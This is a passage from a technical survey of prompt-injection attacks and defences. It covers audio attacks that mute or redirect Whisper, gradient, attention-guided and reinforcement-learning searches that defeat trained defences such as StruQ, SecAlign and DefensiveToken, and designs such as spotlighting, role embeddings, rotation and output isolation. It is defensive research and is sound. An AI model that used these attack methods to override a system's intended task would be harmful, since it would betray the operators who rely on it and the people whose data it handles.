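In a companion study, *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) searched for an audio segment that would make the decoder output its end-of-text token first, leaving the transcript empty. They used the weak attack's limits of 0.64 seconds and a loudness of 0.02, and computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models.

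The segments silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of unseen English recordings, depending on the model. Random noise of the same kind had no effect. The few failures were mostly long recordings, and even their transcripts lost much of their text. The segments also worked on at least 92% of recordings from three other collections, including TED talks and BBC programmes.

Raina and colleagues describe the segment as an acoustic version of the end-of-text token. The sound made the decoder produce that token, although the token itself was never in the input. Software cannot simply ban the token, because every transcript has to end with it.

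The same segments often failed when Whisper was set to translate. On the medium model, they silenced 10.5% of French recordings, 21.7% of Russian ones and 50.7% of German ones. On the smallest model, they still worked at least 94% of the time. The researchers had computed the segments on English speech, so the test changed the language as well as the task, and the results don't show whether the translate token caused the failures.

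Both attacks required gradients, and therefore the weights, which OpenAI has published for Whisper. A segment computed for one Whisper model is unlikely to work on a model left out of the search, though the researchers could compute segments that worked on several models at once. The task-switching attack could only switch Whisper to a task it could already do. Raina and Gales left out the smaller models because those models translated too poorly to be worth redirecting.

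These experiments show that input data can override a task token even when nobody can forge the token. They are now two years old, and neither included a model trained to resist such sounds, so they cannot show how often a current speech model would fail.

### Why text is harder to search

A 0.64-second audio segment contains 10,240 numbers, and the attacker can change each one by a tiny amount. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of tiny changes, so the attacker can combine thousands of them into a large effect. In text, the attacker has to replace whole tokens. Each new token has a different embedding, and the gradient at the old embedding gives only a rough estimate of the replacement's effect.

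Trying every possibility is also out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

The usual search program for text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Applied to the email translator, it would add a string of tokens *z* to an email *x* and try to reduce

*L*(*z*) = − log *p*(*y*′ | *t*₁, *x* ⊕ *z*)

where *y*′ is the output the attacker wants. This is the Whisper objective for a single email. At each step, the program uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every position in *z*. It then runs the model on several hundred versions that each differ by one token, keeps the best, and starts again. The result usually looks like nonsense. Chen and colleagues report that GCG takes more than 30 minutes for each test item.

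Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested how much the gradient helps GCG. They ran GCG on 50 items for 500 steps, with 512 candidates at each step, and then repeated the search with replacements chosen at random. The two versions did about equally well on average, so in this setting the attack made progress mainly by trying many candidates and keeping the best.

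Chen and colleagues likewise expect attacks on images and speech to be much easier than attacks on text, so the 98.2% result for Whisper can't be used to estimate how well an attack on an email translator would work. But the difficulty with text comes from one search method, and an attacker could use another.

### Optimised attacks on trained defences

StruQ, SecAlign and DefensiveToken all reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to a few percent or less. Optimised attacks succeeded much more often in the developers' own tests. For SecAlign, Chen and colleagues ran three search programs and reported the highest success rate of the three.

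| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In the DefensiveToken paper, Chen and colleagues used only GCG, on four models. The attacker knew the embeddings of the five defensive tokens and could compute gradients with them in place, but could not change or remove them.

| Model | Undefended | Five DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
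|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

DefensiveToken is the closest of the three to a task token, because it puts reserved tokens with trained embeddings in front of the input. It lowered GCG's average success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%. That is still far higher than the rate for hand-written attacks on the same items, which was at most 4.8% on any model.

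SecAlign's results also depend heavily on the model. Its rate is 1% to 2% on the Llama models, but 64.9% on Qwen and 81.7% on Falcon. StruQ's rate on Llama 3 is 45% in one table and 2.9% in the other. The version with the 2.9% rate was trained on the model's own answers, and the 45% is the highest of three attacks. Still, developers would get a very different impression of the defence depending on which figure they saw.

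A low attack success rate may also reflect a weak search. On Llama 3, GCG made so little progress against SecAlign that its final loss was higher than its starting loss against StruQ. Only a better search can show whether the model was robust or GCG got stuck.

### Aiming at attention

Pandya and colleagues built a better search. GCG rewards a change only if it makes the wanted output more likely, which gives the program little guidance when that output is still very improbable. They added an earlier phase that tries to draw the model's attention to the injected instruction. It reduces

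*L*ₐₜₜ = Σₕ *w*ₕ · (1 − *A*ₕ)

where *A*ₕ is the share of attention head *h* that falls on the injected instruction as the model writes its answer. The weight *w*ₕ is larger for heads whose attention strongly affects the probability of the wanted output, and the researchers ignored the least sensitive 75% of heads. After this phase, ordinary GCG took over from the best text found so far.

The method exploits the competition for attention between the operator's tokens and the data within each head.

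Pandya and colleagues attacked SecAlign models supplied by its developers. They allowed each attack 20 to 35 tokens, and always placed 20 after the injected instruction and any others before it.

| Tokens added | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, attention first | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, attention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
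| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Mistral, the new attack succeeded 75% of the time with 20 tokens, the limit in SecAlign's own tests. On Llama 3, it succeeded 20% of the time with 20 tokens and 57.5% with 25. Only the five added tokens came before the instruction, so their position may have mattered as much as their number.

Each figure comes from only 40 test items. The 57.5% represents 23 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 72%, but the gap from the original 1% on Mistral is still far too large to be chance. Ordinary GCG reached 32.5% in this study with the same number of tokens. Pandya and colleagues found that results depended strongly on the random text used to start a search. They recommend that evaluations try several starting points and report how success grows with the attacker's budget.

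StruQ did worse. GCG alone succeeded on 28 of the 40 items for Mistral and 23 for Llama 3. The attention-based attack then succeeded on 10 of the remaining items for Mistral and 8 for Llama 3, bringing the totals to 38 and 31.

These attacks require the weights and the complete prompt, and Pandya and colleagues concede that an attacker often would not know the whole prompt. The email translator lacks this protection because its prompt contains only the task token, the email, which the attacker writes, and perhaps a boundary token. Keeping the weights private would therefore matter more for this service than for one with a long confidential instruction.

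### Attacks that work in ordinary language

A defence can also look strong because its developers tested too few kinds of attack. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the main evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign relied largely on one injected request, to print a fixed word. They argue that tests should combine many target tasks with many injected ones and include adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defence. When they tested the two defences this way, both remained vulnerable to existing attacks and were more vulnerable to adaptive ones.

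*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive adaptive evaluation, covering 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, and they mostly used two methods that avoid gradients. In the first, a language model writes candidate attacks and is trained on their scores through reinforcement learning. In the second, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful candidates. Because both methods change whole sentences, they can make changes in one step that would take GCG many token replacements, some of which might temporarily weaken the attack.

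The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. The search often produced successful texts that imitated system-level instructions, the kind of role imitation that Ye and colleagues studied. On AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, the other method had a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, compared with 2% for the standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not test DefensiveToken.

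Their attack on Data Sentinel is especially close to the email service. This defence checks whether a piece of data stops a second model from repeating a secret string. The main model had one classification task, such as judging sentiment, and the attacker tried to make it perform another, such as detecting spam. The search found text that passed the check and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The text described the spam decision as depending on sentiment, rather than ordering the model to abandon its task. The model's task came from a written instruction, so the result doesn't directly apply to a task token, but a sender could try the same approach on a model that checks for sales pitches.

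People are still better than automated search at finding these inputs. More than 500 participants competed to break some of the defences. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. An attack that takes many attempts may not be worthwhile against a service that detects repeated failures. But a customer who can send thousands of emails and see each translation has much of what is needed for such an attack.

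### What remains untested for a text task token

The Whisper experiments tested a task token, but the data was sound. The attacks on StruQ, SecAlign and DefensiveToken used text, but those models still have to follow written instructions. A translator that takes its task only from *t*₁ does not need to, and training it on emails full of commands could suppress the tendency to follow them, which many of these attacks exploit. An override is therefore probably harder to find in such a translator, though experiments would have to show how much harder.

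Such an experiment could copy the one on Whisper. The developer would run the two-task model on many emails under the sales token *t*₂ and record its answers. They would then use a search program to look for a single passage that makes the model give those answers under *t*₁, and test the passage on new emails. The program should use both token replacement and whole-sentence rewriting, since each can find passages the other misses. A second search should take the translation of an email as its target and look for a passage that produces it under *t*₂, because one task may be easier to override than the other.

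The developer could also train against the attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Chen and colleagues considered this for SecAlign and estimated that it would take thousands of GPU-hours even on a small dataset. A task-token model might need far fewer examples, but with 1,500 training emails and half an hour per attack, one round would still take 750 hours, and the attacks would become outdated as the weights changed.

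### What a certified bound would have to show

No number of failed attacks proves that an override doesn't exist. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. A certified bound would be a mathematical proof about a particular trained model. For the email translator, it could take this form:

*p*(*W* | *t*₁, *x*) ≤ *δ* for every email *x* of at most *n* tokens

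where *W* is the set of outputs that belong to any task other than translation, and *δ* is a small number such as one in a million.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every email. The attacker writes the whole message, so a proof that covered only small changes to a known, honest email would be of little use. Checking every possible email one at a time is impossible, so the proof would have to be derived from the model's weights.

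Some of the work is easy. If the scores in an attention head cannot exceed a known maximum, the task token always keeps some of that head's attention. Suppose the token has a score of 4 and the email has 100 tokens, all with the maximum score of 6. The token's weight is then

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 100 · *e*⁶) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 40,343) ≈ 0.0014

No email of that length can push the weight below 0.14% in this head, but a bound that small guarantees almost nothing about the output. The proof would also have to show that this remaining contribution, together with those from all the other heads, is enough to keep the model translating through every later layer. It would have to cover each word of the output, since an override could begin halfway through. The developer would also need a new proof after any further training.

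The set *W* also needs an exact definition, which is difficult for translation because no simple rule separates all faithful French versions of an email from all other French text. Using another model as the judge would not help, since an attacker might fool that model too.

For the sales check, defining an override as any output other than "yes" or "no" would be too narrow. If the software allows only those two outputs, the probability of any other is zero, and the developer can establish this bound without analysing the network. But the attack on Data Sentinel shows how little the bound would cover. An email could lead the model to answer a different yes-or-no question, and the output would still be permitted.

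## Secret markers, marks on every token and separate channels

A reserved token at a fixed place in the sequence is one way to keep an email's text from acting as an instruction. A developer can also surround the email with a marker that changes with every request, label every token in it, or give it to a model that cannot take actions. An attacker may again try to forge, imitate or override the signal.

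### Markers that change with every request

Many developers reach a model through another company's interface and can't add tokens to its vocabulary, but they can still change the email's text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a marker between all its words. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case, the system message describes the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text.

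The Microsoft researchers tested OpenAI models from 2023 on 1,000 documents that contained a command to reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking reduced a rate of about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0%. Datamarking did not lower performance on four standard language tests. GPT-3.5 did much worse on encoded text because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well. All the attacks were variations on one simple command, and none was designed to beat the defence.

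An attacker who knows a fixed marker can type it, so Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that their system message has leaked and to choose a new marker at random for each request. Even an attacker who knows the whole design then has to guess the next marker. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, a guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, which is about one in 33.5 million for five characters from a set of 32. A reserved token behind a safe encoder is better protected, because no guess can succeed.

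However, the marker has to change before an attacker can learn and reuse it. Suppose an agent reads several web pages under one marker. Instructions in the first page might lead the model to request a web address containing the marker, and the attacker's server could then put the marker in the second page. Using a new marker for each piece of untrusted text would prevent this.

Keeping a marker secret does little to stop an attacker from imitating it. A program that looks for the end of the email compares every character with the true marker, but a model doesn't do this unless it has learned to in training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, misspelled boundary markers worked about as well as correct ones. An attacker could put a different random-looking string in the email, then continue as if the operator were speaking. Hines and colleagues did not measure how often a model would accept the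 wrong string.

An attacker can undo ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, by sending a command that is already shifted. The service's own encoding then turns the command back into plain English. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they call one-way. Anyone can decode base64, but its output has no spaces and almost no punctuation, so an attacker has little room to make the encoded text read as a sentence. The model still has to decode the email to translate it, which puts the command in readable form.

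Spotlighting may also work for a different reason than its designers intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a control token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to recognise them. If so, the defence works more by disrupting the command than by showing the model where the text came from, and an attacker could look for wording that the model still recognises with the control tokens inserted.

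### Why a model that reads a code doesn't verify it

Cryptographers have a standard way to prove who sent a message. The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code, and changing one letter of the message makes the code invalid. HMAC is a widely used example.

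*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses HMAC to generate five new tags for every request. Two surround the user's instruction and the external text. The other three label the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to any other instructions. The model may answer an injected command if it puts the answer under the last tag. Ordinary code then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest. This avoids a conflict between the developer's order to ignore additional instructions and the attacker's order to ignore previous ones.

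The method needs no training, but each task needs a carefully designed prompt. Wang and colleagues report that various attacks had a success rate near 0% on GPT-3.5, and that an attack optimised with access to the weights had a success rate of 0% on Llama 3. The attacker could simulate the tags while optimising that attack but could not know the tags in the final prompt.

The final comparison is exact, but it shows only that the model copied a tag from its prompt. The program does not check whether the answer under that tag responds to the user's instruction. If an email leads the model to treat a command as the user's, the model puts the result under the authorised tag, so the attacker never has to learn the tag. Random strings would work equally well as tags, because no part of the system verifies a message against its code.

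Giving the model the key wouldn't help. An attacker could send an email asking the model to reveal it, and even if the model calculated a code correctly, the result would be only one more influence on the next token. A program can stop when a code is wrong, but a model that has read a wrong code still gives a probability to every possible continuation, including some that follow the email's instructions.

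### A label that travels beside the text

A developer who runs the model can send the source of each token outside the text altogether. The software supplies two numbers for every position, the token's identifier and a label for its role. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give the network the sum

*E*[*x*ₘ] + *S*[*h*ₘ]

where *x*ₘ is the identifier at position *m*, *h*ₘ is the role label, *E* is the usual embedding matrix, and *S* is a small learned table with one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. The word "stop" selects the same row of *E* in the operator's instruction and in an email, but a different row of *S*.

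The email's author cannot forge this label by what they write. The characters they choose influence the identifiers, but the software sets *h*ₘ according to where the text came from. Even a real reserved marker inside the email would be labelled as data. The protection depends on the software labelling each source correctly.

Wu and colleagues argue that boundary tokens carry the information at only a few positions, and that it may fade over a long input. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 once on ordinary examples and once with injected commands added. The table shows average success rates for four hand-written attacks, calculated from the robustness scores they report.

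| Training examples | Position of the command | Reserved delimiters | Role embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | end of the data | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary | start and end | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| With injected commands | end of the data | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| With injected commands | start and end | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The training examples mattered far more than the label. A row of *S* has no meaning at the start of training, and the network could learn to ignore it. The label helped most with attacks unlike those in training. Answer quality changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has only limited robustness against adaptive attacks. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), a later variant, adds a second learned table for the role labels, so the shift in meaning can vary within a role.

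Yang and colleagues later tested a released model with role embeddings and a version of the same model without them. Attacks using misspelled markers succeeded 5.4% of the time with the embeddings and 74.0% without them, but plain commands succeeded more often with the embeddings (15.5%) than without them (7.4%). The embeddings evidently helped against imitated boundaries but did not make the model less likely to follow a command in the data.

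### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* changes the embeddings of data tokens with a fixed rotation, which adds no parameters to the model. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, *e*₄, …) → (−*e*₂, *e*₁, −*e*₄, *e*₃, …)

For example, (3, 1, −2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, −2). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it. The developer then fine-tunes the model to read the rotated tokens. In a trial of eight angles on one model, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

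The researchers trained six models on ordinary examples, without any attacks. Rotation raised the separation score on SEP by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models using boundary tokens and a written explanation. The next table shows average attack success across the six models. BIPIA and StruQ are sets of fixed attacks.

| Test | Boundary tokens | Role embeddings | Rotation |
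|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, command at the end | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, command at the start and end | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. With the command at the end, rotation lowered StruQ's rate from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral 7B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Role embeddings did little here, unlike in Wu and colleagues' results, so their benefit seems to depend on the model and the training.

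One explanation is that rotation keeps instructions and data easier to tell apart in later layers. Just after the embedding step, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly with either method. In later layers, its accuracy with role embeddings fell to about what it was for an ordinary model, while with rotation it stayed higher. In another experiment, when the researchers left the injected text in the data but gave it unrotated embeddings, the model carried out the injected request almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

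*ASIDE* reports little loss of quality on its own tests, but Yang and colleagues found a clear loss of accuracy in the released model.

### Repeating the label at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input weakens on its way through the network. They therefore add one before every layer:

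*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *S*ⱼ[*k*ᵢ]

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the list of numbers for token *i* at layer *j*, *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level, and *S*ⱼ is that layer's own table. Another table follows the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so three privilege levels require 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra parameters, about 0.005% of the model.

All the methods compared stopped nearly every hand-written attack. Their results differed under GCG, the token-replacement search, which optimised 100 tokens placed before the injected command. Its gradients passed through the labels, so the search took the defence into account. These results are for models trained with preference optimisation, as in SecAlign.

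| Model | Reserved delimiters | Label at the input | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, adding the label at every layer again worked best. Attacks still succeeded 4.1%, 22.6% and 11.3% of the time, even though the search ran for only 50 steps instead of 200. Answer quality fell by at most 4.2%, for Llama 3.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. Kariyappa and Suh state that their method gives no formal guarantee. Against SecAlign, better searches found many inputs that GCG had missed, so these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

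For the email translator, a data label adds no new information, because everything after the translation token *t*₁ is always email and the network could learn that from position alone. It might help more to repeat the *task* at every layer, by having the software add a learned vector for translation or for the sales check to the network's numbers there. Because the vector would be outside the token sequence, no text could forge it, and a long email could not weaken it by drawing attention away from *t*₁. The later layers would still combine it with the email's content, so the email could still override the task, as audio could with Whisper even though no recording could forge its task token. None of these papers tested this design.

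### Reading the email in isolation

The alternative is to accept that an email may take over the model that reads it, and to limit the harm the model can then do. That model has no tools, no memory and no access to other customers' data. It returns a record with fixed fields, such as whether the email is a sales pitch, which of five departments should receive it, and a date within the next year. Ordinary code checks each value and rejects any that isn't allowed. Only the checked values reach the part of the system that can send messages or change a calendar.

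Let *R* be the set of records the code accepts, *q* the operator's request, and *g* the rest of the system. For every possible email,

action ∈ { *g*(*q*, *r*) : *r* ∈ *R* }

In this example, *R* has 2 × 5 × 365 = 3,650 members. The developer can check what the system would do with each one and remove any harmful action. The bound holds even if the attacker completely controls the reading model, because it depends on the checking code rather than on anything a model has learned. Task tokens, secret markers and labels can't give this guarantee because they only change the probabilities of a model's output.

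The guarantee fails if free text gets through. If the record has a summary field and a second model with tools reads it, the attacker can try to control what the summary says. An error message that quotes the email gives the attacker the same opportunity. The record's values can also be wrong, so a salesperson's email might still get the answer "no" or go to the wrong department.

A translation is free text, so it can't pass through such a check. The code can deliver it straight to the customer without letting any model with tools read it. This protects the calendar, but the reading model might still write a poem instead of a translation, and *t*₁ and its training have to prevent that.

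Isolation also rules out work that many people want from an assistant. The system can't read an unusual request and plan a suitable response, because the developer has to decide in advance which facts may leave the email. Some research systems try to permit more while keeping control outside the model. *ASIDE* mentions two, CaMeL and FIDES, and suggests combining them with its own method.

### Whether a model can separate the two by itself

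David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, objected that a model only ever has a next token. That is true of a standard model, but a model with role labels receives those labels as well as tokens. His warning against expecting a complete fix still applies to such a model, because the labels affect its output only through learned weights.

*ASIDE* calls its method "a path towards a principled solution". Kariyappa and Suh note that early networks received position information only at the input, and that performance improved when later networks used it in every layer. They expect a similar benefit from using privilege labels in every layer, and their results against GCG support this. In 2024, Hines and colleagues found the idea of a separate channel for instructions compelling, but thought that current architectures did not allow it "in any straightforward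 way".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as separation. Researchers have already achieved it in the sense that a reliable label reaches the network. No trained defence described here meets the stricter standard that no email can ever change the task, because attacks still succeeded against some and nobody has proved that they can't succeed against the rest. The sceptics have the better case on this stricter standard, though their argument doesn't rule out a proof for a small model with one narrow task.

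Complete separation might also be undesirable in a general assistant. Suppose an operator tells an agent to install a software update, and the agent then reads a notice that the update deletes customer records. A sensible agent would stop and ask, so outside text has to be able to change what it does. But an attacker can write a false notice, so the agent has to judge whether the notice is true, which it can't do from a label of origin alone. The email translator doesn't have this problem, because nothing in an email is a good reason to stop translating.
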